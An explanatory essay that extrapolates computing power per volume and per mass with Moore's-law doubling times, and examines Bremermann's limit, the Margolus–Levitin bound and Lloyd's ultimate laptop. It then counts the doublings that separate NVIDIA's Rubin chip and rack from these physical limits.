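# Extrapolating Computing Power per Volume with Moore's Law, and Why the 18-Month Doubling Fails

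## What does it mean to extrapolate computing power per volume?

Extrapolating computing power per volume means taking the amount of calculation that a litre of hardware performs today, assuming that this amount doubles at a fixed interval, and working out when it would reach some target. Forecasters often use an interval of 18 months and cite Moore's law for it. The target may be a physical limit, such as Bremermann's limit, a quantum-mechanical bound on how fast a given mass can process information. The arithmetic is simple, but choosing the inputs is harder because "computing power" can mean several quantities and Moore's law describes only one of them.

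### Transistors, chips and Moore's law

A transistor is a microscopic electrical switch. In the type that modern chips use, a voltage on one terminal (the gate) controls whether current flows from a second (the source) to a third (the drain). On and off stand for one and zero, the two values of a bit. Designers wire a few transistors together into logic gates, which compute elementary functions such as AND, OR and NOT, and wire those into larger circuits. A simple circuit for addition takes fewer than 30 transistors, according to Intel's *The Transistor, Explained*. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon on which a manufacturer forms all the transistors and their wiring together. A modern processor has billions of transistors.

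Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on an economical chip doubles at a regular interval. Gordon Moore, who directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, put the interval at one year in 1965 and at two years in 1975. The most economical chip is the one with the lowest cost per component. Moore (1965) explained in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* that this cost falls as more components share the same piece of silicon and the same package, until defects ruin so many chips that it rises again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore expected that number to be about 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975.

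Moore extrapolated from only five data points. He drew a line through values from 1959 to 1964 and extended it to 1975, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, an entry on the origin of the law. He used a logarithmic scale, on which each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, so a straight line means a constant rate of growth, as Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) points out. Physics does not require the line to stay straight, and Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* calls Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature".

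### Which quantity doubles?

People have since attached Moore's name to many other trends. *Engines of Parsimony* (2020), a paper on the physical limits of computing speed, lists clock speed (the number of steps a processor takes each second), the combined speed of the 500 fastest supercomputers, and the amount of storage per dollar. Confusing these trends did little harm while they all rose together. But the clock speed of consumer processors has since stayed at about 3 to 4 gigahertz, while transistor counts have kept rising.

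| Quantity | Usual unit | What can raise it on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | a plain count | larger chips, or several chips in one package |
| Transistors per area (transistor density) | millions per square millimetre | smaller or more closely packed transistors |
| Operations per second | FLOP/s, or bit operations per second | more circuits at work at once, or shorter numbers |
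| Operations per second per volume (computing density) | operations per second per litre | stacked layers, or less empty space in the machine |
| Operations per second per mass | operations per second per kilogram | lighter housing and cooling |
| Operations per energy | operations per joule | lower voltages, or shorter wires |
| Operations per second per price | FLOP/s per dollar | cheaper manufacture, or smaller profit margins |

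The first two rows, transistors per chip and transistor density, can change independently. Intel's 1997 version of the Pentium II processor had 7.5 million transistors on 195 square millimetres of silicon, and the 1998 version had the same number on 113, so density rose by about 70 percent. Manufacturers can also raise the count without raising density by joining chips together. NVIDIA builds Rubin, a current processor for AI work, from two pieces of silicon in a single package. Its total of 336 billion transistors is about double what one piece would hold at the same density.

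Counting operations per second takes more care, because operations differ in size. A bit operation is one elementary change of one bit. Engineers rate AI chips in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), each an arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a movable decimal point. Each floating-point operation consists of many bit operations, and longer numbers require more of them. Rubin's top speed of 50 petaflops, or 5 × 10^16 operations per second, applies to numbers only four bits long. Halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles a chip's throughput, according to a rule of thumb from the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that part of the past decade's growth in FLOP/s came from making each operation smaller.

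The same overview shows how much the rates can differ within one product family. Nvidia's P100 chip cost 5,700 dollars in 2016, and its H100 cost 34,000 dollars in 2022. The H100 does seventeen times as much computation per dollar, and hence about a hundred times as much per chip. Epoch AI finds that performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, doubling roughly every 18 months, while performance per dollar has doubled only about every 2.5 years. An 18-month doubling therefore still holds for performance per chip, but the price per chip has also risen.

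None of this is yet a quantity per volume. Moore's law counts components on a flat surface, and Moore saw an advantage in the flatness. If engineers could shrink a fast computer of 1965 to the volume of its components alone, Moore wrote, it would glow with its own heat, whereas a flat chip has a cooling surface close to every component. To get from area to volume, a forecaster has to multiply three factors:

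operations per second per volume = (transistors per area) × (layers of transistors per unit of height) × (operations per second per transistor)

Moore's law applies only to the first factor. If the other two stay fixed, computing density doubles whenever transistor density does. If engineers could also pack layers more closely in proportion as transistors shrank, each doubling of transistors per area would multiply computing density by 2^1.5, or about 2.8. If heat instead forced them to run each transistor more slowly, computing density would less than double. For Rubin, the last factor is about 150,000 four-bit operations per second per transistor. This is thousands of times lower than the rate at which a transistor can switch, because each operation uses many transistors and many others only store or move data.

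A chip's computing density also varies greatly depending on whether we count the volume of the silicon alone, the package around it, or the whole machine with its fans and power supply. The problem is easier for a theoretical limit. Lloyd sets the mass at one kilogram and the volume at one litre for the "ultimate laptop", an imagined computer that runs at the limits of physics.

### The doubling formula

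Let C be the current value of the quantity, L the target, and τ (the Greek letter tau) the doubling time. After n doublings the quantity has grown from C to C × 2^n. Setting that equal to L and solving for n gives

n = log2(L/C)

time to target = n × τ

where log2 of a number is the power to which one must raise 2 to get that number. Take a thousandfold gain. Since 2^10 is 1,024, a thousandfold gain is very nearly 10 doublings, and at 18 months each they take 15 years.

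A factor of ten is always log2(10) = 3.32 doublings, whether the quantity goes from 10 to 100 or from 10^40 to 10^41. That takes about five years at 18 months per doubling, or about 6.6 years at two years per doubling. Physicists usually state very large gaps in powers of ten, so the easiest way to calculate the time needed to close one is to multiply the number of powers by 3.32 and by the doubling time.

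The formula can also be used to calculate a doubling time from past growth. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* gives the average number of transistors per microprocessor as 2,308 in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021. That is growth by a factor of about 25 million, or 24.6 doublings in 50 years, so the count doubled every 2.03 years on average. If it had doubled every 18 months, the average microprocessor in 2021 would have had about 25 trillion transistors, more than 400 times the actual number.

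Sources often give an annual growth rate instead. A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year doubles every log(2)/log(1 + g) years. The conversion is worth doing by hand because published figures can be inconsistent. Epoch AI says the energy efficiency of leading chips grows by roughly 40 percent a year and doubles about every 2.7 years, but 40 percent annual growth gives a doubling time of 2.1 years (a 2.7-year doubling time corresponds to 29 percent). Epoch AI also gives the example of a 2024 chip that does about three times as much computation per watt as one from 2020. That implies a doubling time of 2.5 years, which is closer to 2.7 than to 2.1.

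### Two assumptions

The formula holds only if C and L are in the same units and τ stays constant from C to L.

Chip makers count floating-point operations and physicists count changes of single bits, so comparing chips with physical limits requires a conversion. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) compare today's chips, at about 10^13 floating-point operations per joule, with the Landauer limit, which is the least heat that erasing one bit can release. That limit allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. An operation on eight-bit numbers takes two numbers in and gives one back, so it discards at least eight bits, which they round up to ten to cover the intermediate steps. The ceiling is then 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, some 6.5 factors of ten above present chips. Reaching it would take between 21 and 22 doublings,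 or about 32 years at 18 months each. Without the conversion, the gap would come out as 7.5 factors of ten and the date would be five years later.

A tenfold error in C or L shifts the forecast by only five years, however distant the target is, because C and L enter only through a logarithm. An error in the doubling time τ is worse because it changes the whole wait in proportion. Replacing 18 months with two years lengthens any forecast by a third, adding five years to a forecast of 15 years and fifty to one of 150.

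τ may not be constant. Moore doubled the interval within ten years of proposing it. *AI Chips*, a 2020 report from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reported that transistor density was taking longer to double because transistors only a few atoms wide are so hard to shrink further. The interval could in principle also become shorter. In one well-known argument for runaway progress, computers would some day do the research that makes computers faster, so each doubling would speed up the work on the next.

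### Why forecasters of AI make the calculation

That argument appears in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), a paper by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter on the technological singularity, a hypothetical runaway in which technical advances keep accelerating themselves. Hutter uses the word "comp" for computational resources and takes Moore's law to imply that comp "doubles every 1.5 years". He reports a belief, based on extrapolating this rate, that the raw power of a single computer would match that of a human brain within 20 to 30 years. That period allows 13 to 20 doublings, a gain of about ten thousand to a million times. Hutter says estimates of the brain's capacity cluster around 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. He adds that, as long as people want more comp, the trend could last for many more decades before it reaches "computronium", the best possible computer per unit of matter.

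The end point matters to Hutter because it limits an inward explosion, Hutter's term for turning a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers. The process has to stop at computronium, so the further away that is, the more room there is for change. Davidson and colleagues measure the distance to physical limits for the same reason, since AI systems that design better chips cannot gain much if chips are already near those limits. Physicists have made similar estimates without AI in mind. Lloyd estimates that Moore's law would need 250 years to close the gap of forty orders of magnitude between an ordinary computer and the ultimate laptop, and considers it highly unlikely that the trend will last. *Universal Limits on Computation* applies the method to all the matter and energy that a civilisation could ever reach, and concludes that Moore's law cannot continue unabated for more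 than 600 years. Hutter also grants that engineering difficulties may stop the inward explosion well before computronium.

Hutter's argument is weaker where it moves between quantities. Moore counted components on a chip, the comparison with the brain requires operations per second in one computer, and computronium is defined by computation per unit of matter. A doubling time for one of these does not apply to the others. Operations per second have grown faster than forecast. A single Rubin processor in 2026 exceeds Hutter's upper figure for the brain, six years before the earliest date in the forecast range. It does so by using four-bit arithmetic and two large pieces of silicon side by side, neither of which brings a kilogram or a litre of matter closer to its computational limit.

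## What is Bremermann's limit, and does it apply to volume?

Bremermann's limit is the maximum number of bits per second that a given mass can process. It equals mc²/h, or about 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second per kilogram. It gives forecasters a numerical end point for Hutter's inward explosion. But the formula depends on mass, not volume, so it does not by itself limit how much computing a litre can do.

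### Bremermann's derivation

*Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (Bremermann, 1962) starts from the fact that a machine has to represent information physically, for example as holes in a paper tape or as the magnetisation of a small ring. Bremermann, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, supposed that a machine used energy levels to do this.

1. A machine of mass m contains at most E = mc² of energy, where c is the speed of light. For one kilogram this is 8.99 × 10^16 joules.
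2. A receiver can tell two energy levels apart only if they differ by some minimum amount ΔE. The machine stores the most bits if it splits its energy into E/ΔE separate markers, each of which is either empty or holds ΔE. Eight units of energy in a single marker give nine possible levels, or 3.2 bits, while eight markers with one unit each give 8 bits.
3. Measuring an energy to within ΔE takes a time Δt of at least h/ΔE. Here h is Planck's constant, the quantum of action, equal to 6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds.
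4. In a time Δt the machine can therefore read at most E/ΔE = EΔt/h bits, which is mc²/h bits per second.

Dividing 8.99 × 10^16 by 6.63 × 10^-34 gives 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second per kilogram, or 1.36 × 10^47 per gram. Bremermann rounded this up and published 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram, which is about 50% higher. The mass includes the power supply. "Processing" a bit means sending it over a channel inside the machine, such as the connection between the memory and the arithmetic unit.

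Bremermann (1967), in *Quantum noise and information*, a paper for a 1965 symposium, uses a more direct argument. A signal of frequency ν comes in quanta of energy hν, and a single quantum cannot have more energy than the whole machine, which has mc². The frequency therefore cannot exceed mc²/h.

Neither argument was meant for forecasting. In 1962 Bremermann wanted to show that faster machines would never solve certain search problems. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running for as long as the Earth has existed, could process about 10^93 bits, but chess has about 10^120 possible sequences of moves. An error of a few powers of ten hardly matters for that purpose. Bremermann called the bound a conjecture and conceded that it was not sharp, but thought it important because it applied to every design of computer.

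### What the critics objected to

The weak point is step 3, which relies on the energy-time uncertainty relation. This relation limits how fast a system can change. A quantum state whose energy has a spread of ΔE needs a time of at least h/4ΔE to turn into an orthogonal state, meaning one that a measurement can distinguish from it with certainty. People often take the relation to mean that measuring energy accurately takes a long time, but Lloyd calls this reading a fallacy that the physicists Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm had put to rest.

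Bremermann's later version of the bound multiplies E/h by log2(1 + 4π), or about 3.8. Bekenstein and Schiffer (1990), in *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information*, also object that this factor comes from Claude Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, which belongs to classical physics, and from an obscure argument that equates the noise with quantum uncertainty.

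Bekenstein and Schiffer nevertheless recovered the original E/h with a better argument. A signal that lasts for a time τ is built, to a good approximation, from frequencies that are whole multiples of 1/τ, so the energies of its quanta are multiples of h/τ. A signal with energy E therefore contains at most Eτ/h of these units. They showed that n units allow at most 2^n different signals, so n units can carry at most n bits. The signal therefore carries at most Eτ/h bits, or E/h bits per second.

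This result applies to one communication channel. If many channels share the same energy, the bound grows with the logarithm of their number, and for a million orderly parallel channels it is about twenty times higher. Bremermann had assumed that the number of channels made no difference. So 1.36 × 10^50 is a reasonable limit on what one kilogram's worth of energy can send down a single channel, but a computer contains many channels and does more than send signals. The physicist Rolf Landauer thought such problems were typical of quick estimates of the ultimate limits on information handling, writing in *Zig Zag Path to Understanding* (1994) that "all of the first answers have been misleading".

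### The Margolus–Levitin bound

In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, Margolus and Levitin derived a limit on how many distinguishable states a physical system can pass through per second. For a classical computer, this is the maximum number of operations per second, because each operation moves the machine into a new distinguishable state. The limit depends on the system's average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy. Earlier bounds used the spread of the energy, ΔE, which can be very large even when the average is modest, so they did not limit the speed of a system with a fixed average energy.

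The proof is short. A quantum state is a sum of components with definite energies E_n. Let p_n be the weight of each component, with the weights adding up to 1. As time passes, each component rotates in phase at a rate E_n/ħ, where ħ is h/2π. The overlap between the state at the start and the state after a time t is

S(t) = Σ p_n e^(−iE_n t/ħ)

and the two states are distinguishable with certainty only when S is zero. For every x of zero or more, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to each component and adding up gives

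Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S

When S is zero, its real part (Re S) and imaginary part (Im S) are both zero, which leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t is at least h/4E. A system with average energy E can therefore pass through at most 4E/h, or 2E/πħ, distinguishable states per second. A system that combines the energies 0 and 2E in equal parts reaches this bound by alternating between two states.

Lloyd puts E = mc² into 4E/h and gets 5.4258 × 10^50 operations per second for one kilogram, exactly four times Bremermann's limit of mc²/h. For a forecast the difference is small, only two doublings, or three years at 18 months each. Bremermann's limit is for bits sent, while Lloyd's is for changes of state. The rate 4E/h applies to a system flipping between two states. Margolus and Levitin found that a system running through a long sequence of different states can change state at a rate of at most 2E/h,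 and Lloyd also halves the rate for more complicated operations.

The maximum number of operations per second does not depend on how engineers arrange the machine. If they divide the energy among N logic gates, each gate runs N times more slowly, so the total stays the same. The bound depends on the energy the machine holds, whereas the Landauer limit concerns energy lost as heat. In principle, a gate can recover the energy it uses for an operation.

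Quantum computers already run at this speed if E includes only the energy of the interactions that drive their gates. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* makes this point about early quantum computers, and *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) repeats it. That energy is a minute part of mc². The rest is in the mass of the atoms and does no computing.

### From mass to volume

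To get a limit per litre, we have to multiply the limit per kilogram by a density. Lloyd uses one kilogram in one litre, which is the density of water, so the two limits are numerically equal and the assumption is easy to miss.

| What fills the litre | Mass | Bremermann's limit, in bits per second | Doublings above water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 1 kg | 1.4 × 10^50 | 0 |
| Silicon | 2.3 kg | 3.2 × 10^50 | 1.2 |
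| Osmium, the densest element | 22.6 kg | 3.1 × 10^51 | 4.5 |
| Matter as dense as an atomic nucleus | 2 × 10^14 kg | 3 × 10^64 | 48 |
| A black hole the size of a one-litre sphere | 4 × 10^25 kg | 6 × 10^75 | 85 |

For ordinary solids, the choice of material hardly changes the end date. At 18 months per doubling, replacing water with silicon postpones it by less than two years, and even osmium postpones it by less than seven.

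As early as November 1960, the mathematician W. W. Bledsoe had to assume a maximum density when he used Bremermann's conjecture to calculate the shortest time in which any computer could fetch information from its memory. That time depends on how much mass lies close enough for a signal to arrive in time. Bremermann reports that Bledsoe assumed 20 grams per cubic centimetre, roughly the density of gold, and got a time of 10^-20 seconds.

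If we don't fix the density, the limit rises with it until the matter collapses into a black hole. Lloyd gives the radius at which this happens, the Schwarzschild radius, as 1.485 × 10^-27 metres for one kilogram, and it grows in proportion to the mass. A one-litre sphere has a radius of 6.2 centimetres. Dividing that by Lloyd's figure gives a maximum mass of about 4 × 10^25 kilograms, or seven times the mass of the Earth. Allowing that much mass would add 85 doublings to the forecast, or about 128 years at 18 months each.

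Even that limit per litre depends on the size of the machine. The mass that a sphere can hold before it collapses into a black hole grows in proportion to its radius, while its volume grows with the cube of the radius, so smaller spheres can be denser. A sphere of one cubic millimetre could hold 10,000 times as much mass per unit of volume as a sphere of one litre. Compressing Lloyd's one-kilogram computer from a litre into a black hole would leave its speed at 5.43 × 10^50 operations per second, so its speed per litre would rise enormously. Its memory would shrink to about 4 × 10^16 bits. Physicists do not yet have the theory of quantum gravity needed to determine whether a black hole could compute at all.

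### The ultimate laptop and ordinary matter

The ultimate laptop would have an ordinary density of one kilogram per litre, but to reach 5.43 × 10^50 operations per second it would have to turn all of its mass into energy and use that energy for computing. Lloyd models the result as a litre of pure radiation with a total energy of 9 × 10^16 joules and a temperature of 5.87 × 10^8 kelvin.

The same model gives the size of the memory, because a system's entropy measures how many different states it can be in, and hence how many bits it can store. For this radiation, the entropy corresponds to 2.13 × 10^31 bits. Lloyd compares the contents of the memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Each bit could flip more than 10^19 times a second, or about ten billion times while light crossed the machine. Most of the work would therefore have to happen in parallel, because distant parts couldn't exchange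 signals between flips.

The laptop would also have to correct errors by radiating the wrong bits away through its surface. Even at this temperature, the surface could radiate only a limited number of bits per second, so the laptop could correct its errors only if fewer than about one operation in ten billion went wrong. Correcting errors at that maximum rate would require a flow of 4.04 × 10^26 watts through the machine, slightly more than the total output of the Sun. The energy passing through in a nanosecond would exceed the laptop's entire mc². Lloyd concludes that a real machine would have to run well below the maximum speed.

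The same paper has a less extreme estimate, more useful for thinking about hardware, in which the matter stays cold and solid. A kilogram of ordinary matter contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each nucleus stores one bit, and the natural electromagnetic interactions between nuclei and electrons perform the logic, each bit can undergo about 10^15 operations per second, for a total of 10^40 operations per second. Quantum computers that use single atoms as bits already exist, so storing information at this scale is possible, but Lloyd warns that reading it out would be hard. At 10^12 bits per second, reading and rewriting even 10^23 bits one after another would take thousands of years.

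Going from 10^40 to 5.43 × 10^50 takes nearly 36 doublings, or 53 years at 18 months each. This stretch is more than a quarter of the forty orders of magnitude behind Lloyd's 250-year estimate, and during it the computer would have to stop being made of atoms. A forecast that ends at Bremermann's limit also includes most of this stretch. Better chip manufacturing cannot achieve these gains, because chips get their speed from moving electrons and do not use the mass of the nuclei.

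### Does energy limit speed at all?

The Margolus–Levitin theorem limits how fast a system can move between distinguishable states. It limits computers only if every logic operation moves the machine into a new distinguishable state. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, showed that a quantum computer can perform logic operations without doing so each time.

The design builds on earlier work by the physicists Richard Feynman and Alexei Kitaev. It links the data to a clock, a row of numbered positions. Position 5 goes with the data as they stand after five gates of the circuit, position 6 with the data after six, and so on. The clock behaves like a particle moving along a line, and a quantum particle can be spread over many positions at once. Jordan spreads it over a stretch about as long as the whole calculation. Idle steps before the real gates ensure that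 none of the calculation has been done in advance, and idle steps after them give the particle room to move into once the calculation is complete. In a worked example, a measurement at the end gives a finished result at least 88 percent of the time.

As the particle travels from one end to the other, the machine passes through only about three distinguishable states, whether the circuit has a thousand gates or a million. The number of gates per second for a given energy can therefore grow without limit as the calculation gets longer. The timing of each individual gate is very uncertain, but the uncertainties are linked, so the gates still act in the right order. (Jordan prints the Margolus–Levitin time as h/2E, twice the original value, but nothing in the argument depends on the factor of two.)

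If the forces between the qubits (the quantum versions of bits) have a fixed strength, the machine needs less energy but runs no faster. Making it faster at a fixed energy would require strengthening the forces as the calculation grew longer. The construction therefore does not show that computers can be infinitely fast. Jordan leaves open whether such a machine could tolerate noise and imperfect parts, and thinks it unlikely that the universe allows unlimited speed. The limit would have to come from further assumptions, such as how densely qubits can be packed and how fast signals can travel between them. *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review of the field, reports the same conclusion alongside Lloyd's argument.

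Computing speed per unit of volume does have a limit. If qubits are packed at a density ρ and signals travel at a speed v, an operation on two neighbours takes at least about 1/(ρ^(1/3) × v), because a signal has to cross the gap between them. With every qubit busy, the maximum is then about ρ^(4/3) × v operations per second per unit of volume. A litre of silicon with one qubit per atom would hold 5 × 10^25 qubits, about 0.27 nanometres apart. If signals travel at the speed of light, the limit for that litre is roughly 5 × 10^43 operations per second. This is a few thousand times Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter and millions of times lower than Bremermann's limit for the same litre. It is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it is based on the spacing of parts, which chip makers can improve.

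Sinitsyn (2017), in *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit*, reaches a similar conclusion with a much simpler machine. The state of a single qubit is like a pointer on a dial, where only opposite directions can be distinguished with certainty. Each 1 in a long string of 0s and 1s turns the pointer by 45 degrees, so eight 1s return it to its starting position. The task is to name a number, either 0 or 4, that is not the remainder when the number of 1s is divided by eight. These two remainders correspond to opposite directions, so one measurement at the end is enough to rule out one of them.

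A classical computer would have to keep the running count in ordinary bits and flip at least one of them each time the count increases, moving to a distinguishable state. Such a change requires a half-turn, but the pointer turns only a quarter of that per step, so it can take each step four times as fast with the same strength of control field. Smaller steps increase the advantage proportionally. The task is contrived, and the only application Sinitsyn suggests is cheating at an unusual form of online roulette. But a single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that every step of every computation must take at least h/4E.

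Neither objection disproves the theorem. Sinitsyn accepts as proved that switching between distinguishable states takes a minimum time, and doubts that Jordan's design is a fair comparison, because it is unclear whether correcting its errors would use up the energy it saves. Conventional chips, the hardware that Moore's law describes, store every bit in one of two distinguishable states, so the energy bound still applies to them. The bound does not apply to every computer that physics allows, though Bremermann claimed it did.

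### A loose limit

Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, distinguishes tight limits, which real devices can approach, from loose ones, which lie far beyond anything engineers can build. Markov lists Bremermann's limit among the fundamental limits on energy and time, and notes that several fundamental limits remain very loose.

A limit can also fail because it rests on an unquestioned assumption. According to a standard optics formula, the lasers that chip makers used, with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, could not print features smaller than about 69 nanometres. Manufacturers still used them for the chip generations named 45, 22 and later 14 nanometres. The formula was correct, but it relied on the stencil looking like the pattern it printed, and engineers learned to distort the stencil so that the blurred image came out right. Jordan found a similar gap in the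 energy limit. Forecasts can also be too optimistic. Markov recalls that the industry's roadmap once expected 10-gigahertz processors at the 45-nanometre generation. In practice they ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz, although no fundamental limit prevented higher speeds.

Atomic spacing gives a much tighter limit on device density. Markov puts it at one device per nanometre, even for radically new kinds of device. At that spacing in all three directions, a litre would hold 10^24 devices. If the litre had the density of water, each device would have to process about 10^26 bits per second for the litre to reach Bremermann's limit. That is a hundred billion times the rate that Lloyd allows for a bit in ordinary matter.

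## How many doublings separate today's chips from the limit?

About 92 doublings separate Rubin, NVIDIA's current AI processor, from Bremermann's limit, if we weigh only the silicon and count bit operations. These would take 138 years at 18 months per doubling, or 184 years at two years per doubling. Other choices of what to weigh, what to count and which limit to use give between 58 and 119 doublings.

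### One chip

The calculation needs a mass, a clock speed and a guess at how many transistors switch at once.

1. Each of Rubin's two pieces of silicon is about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, according to NVIDIA. The usual maximum is 26 by 33 millimetres, so together they cover about 1,716 square millimetres. A standard wafer is 0.775 millimetres thick, which gives a volume of 1.33 cubic centimetres and a mass of 3.1 grams.
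2. Rubin performs 1.3 × 10^14 operations per second on 32-bit numbers, according to NVIDIA, and has 224 processing blocks. If each block contains 128 arithmetic units, as in earlier generations, and each unit does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, the clock runs at about 2.3 gigahertz.
3. Suppose that a tenth of the 336 billion transistors switch in each cycle, and count each switch as one bit operation. The chip then performs 7.6 × 10^19 bit operations per second, or 2.5 × 10^22 per kilogram.
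4. Bremermann's limit of 1.36 × 10^50 is 5.5 × 10^27 times higher. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 92.

Measuring by volume gives the same answer, as long as the limit is for a litre of silicon. A litre of these bare chips would perform 5.7 × 10^22 bit operations per second, against a limit of 3.2 × 10^50.

The guess that a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle is probably too high, since much of a processor is memory that sits idle in most cycles. If only one in a hundred switches, the gap grows by 3.3 doublings, or five years at 18 months each. Counting one bit operation per logic gate, with about four transistors to a gate, would add two more doublings. The chip's thickness matters more, because the transistors occupy roughly the top micrometre of the silicon and everything below is mechanical support. Counting only that micrometre would shrink the gap by nearly ten doublings.

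Blackwell, the previous generation, has 208 billion transistors. Assuming the same silicon area and clock speed, it is 93 doublings short of the limit. Rubin is about 0.7 of a doubling closer.

Rubin's silicon contains about 200 billion atoms for every transistor. Shrinking each transistor to a single atom, at the same clock speed, would account for 37 or 38 of the 92 doublings. The other 54 or so would have to come from speed, which would require each atom to process 6 × 10^24 bits per second. In the time available for one bit, light travels about a thirtieth of the width of a proton.

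Heat is just as great an obstacle. NVIDIA specifies 40,000 Rubin chips for a data centre that draws 100 megawatts, which is 2,500 watts per chip, including its share of everything else in the building. At 7.6 × 10^19 bit operations per second, each operation uses about 3 × 10^-17 joules, or some 11,000 times the Landauer limit. A kilogram of hardware running at Bremermann's limit with that efficiency would give off as much power as ten million Suns. If every operation erased one bit at exactly the Landauer limit, at room temperature, the hardware would still give off as much power as about a thousand Suns. Most of the 92 doublings would therefore require computers that recover nearly all the energy they use, which current chips are not designed to do.

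### A whole rack

Three grams of bare silicon can't compute without supporting hardware. The smallest complete machine that NVIDIA designs around 72 Rubin chips is a cabinet called the Vera Rubin NVL72, which also holds 36 general-purpose processors. NVIDIA rates it at 2,520 petaflops for four-bit arithmetic, or 3,600 if the chips can skip some calculations involving zeros. It reaches 288 petaflops for 16-bit arithmetic.

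A rack of this kind is assumed to weigh very roughly 1,500 kilograms, and an error of a factor of two would change the result by only one doubling. At 2,520 petaflops, each kilogram performs 1.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per second, which is 116 doublings below Bremermann's limit. With 16-bit numbers, the gap is 119 doublings. The rack adds 24 to 27 doublings compared with the bare chip, or about 36 to 40 years at 18 months each.

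Two effects produce that difference. One is that most of the rack's weight does none of the calculating we count. The silicon of all 72 Rubin chips weighs about 220 grams, or one part in 6,700 of the rack, which accounts for nearly 13 doublings. *SuperCluster GB300 NVL72* (2026), a datasheet for a rack of the previous generation, lists 18 trays of processors, nine trays of switches to connect them and eight shelves of power supplies. Pumps and pipes for liquid cooling add more weight.

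The other effect comes from the units. The rack's rating counts floating-point operations, which can be converted to bit operations in at least two ways. Davidson and colleagues' method counts discarded bits, so a four-bit operation counts as at least four bit operations, which removes two doublings and leaves 114. Another way is to count the chip's switches. Rubin makes about 7.6 × 10^19 switches per second to deliver 3.5 × 10^16 four-bit operations, or 2,200 switches per operation. This removes 11 doublings instead of two and leaves 105.

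The second method is better here because it treats the rack the same way as the bare chip. The first measures only the minimum that any machine would have to do, so it leaves out most of the switching in today's hardware. Skipping the conversion altogether, which is easy to do when the specification is in petaflops, adds 11 to 14 doublings that do not reflect progress in hardware.

Leaving the rack's memory chips out of the count changes the gap by almost nothing. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) reported NVIDIA's total for the rack as 220 trillion transistors. The 72 Rubin chips account for 24 trillion of these, and the 36 general-purpose processors, with 227 billion each according to Wccftech, add 8 trillion. Most of the rest is probably memory. The Rubin chips have 20.7 terabytes of it attached, or 166 trillion bits, and this kind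 of memory uses one transistor per bit. If a tenth of all 220 trillion transistors switched in every cycle, the gap would shrink by three doublings. But at full bandwidth the chips can read each memory cell only about 70 times a second, while step 3 assumes more than 200 million switches per second for an average transistor.

For the rack, forecasts per litre and per kilogram happen to agree, because a litre of rack weighs about a kilogram, like Lloyd's ultimate laptop. The datasheet for the previous generation gives a height of 2,236 millimetres and a width of 600. With an assumed depth of about 1.1 metres, the cabinet takes up about 1,500 litres. A litre of rack performs about 4 × 10^18 bit operations per second, some 15,000 times fewer than a litre of bare chips would. Engineers could recover part of that factor without shrinking the transistors by packing the same chips more tightly,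 if they could still remove the heat.

### Nearer targets

Bremermann's limit assumes that a computer can use all its mass as energy for computation. A computer that remains solid has a lower limit, for which forecasters usually use Lloyd's estimate of 10^40 operations per second for a kilogram of ordinary matter. Rubin's silicon is 58 doublings short of that, which would take 88 years at 18 months per doubling.

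Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, uses a figure a hundred times higher than Lloyd's. In the *Epilogue* (2005) to *The Singularity Is Near*, he gives a one-kilogram "cold" computer a peak potential of 10^42 calculations per second. According to *Kurzweil and big numbers* (2005), a blog post by a reader of the book, he assumes that a one-kilogram rock can store 10^27 bits and counts only the electromagnetic interactions within it, which gives 10^42 changes of state per second. This is 10^15 changes per bit per second, the same rate as Lloyd's, so the whole difference comes from the number of bits. A kilogram of ordinary matter has about 10^25 nuclei, so Kurzweil needs roughly a hundred bits per atom, compared with one for Lloyd. The factor of a hundred adds between six and seven doublings, or ten years at 18 months each.

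Kurzweil finds the cold computer 10^16 times more powerful than all human brains combined. This comparison has the same problem with units as the petaflops above. The figure for the rock counts changes of state of single bits, while estimates for the brain count calculations. If one calculation took a thousand changes of state, the advantage would fall to 10^13. That would still be enormous, but a kilogram of hardware would reach any given multiple of human brainpower ten doublings later.

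The table combines these choices. The years come from unrounded numbers of doublings.

| What we measure today | Target, per second per kilogram | Doublings | Years at 18 months | Years at 2 years | Years at 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin's silicon, in bit operations | Lloyd's ordinary matter, 10^40 | 58 | 88 | 117 | 146 |
| Rubin's silicon, in bit operations | Kurzweil's cold computer, 10^42 | 65 | 98 | 130 | 163 |
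| Rubin's silicon, in bit operations | Bremermann's limit, 1.36 × 10^50 | 92 | 138 | 184 | 230 |
| Rubin's silicon, in bit operations | Lloyd's ultimate laptop, 5.43 × 10^50 | 94 | 141 | 188 | 235 |
| Whole rack, in bit operations | Bremermann's limit | 105 | 157 | 210 | 262 |
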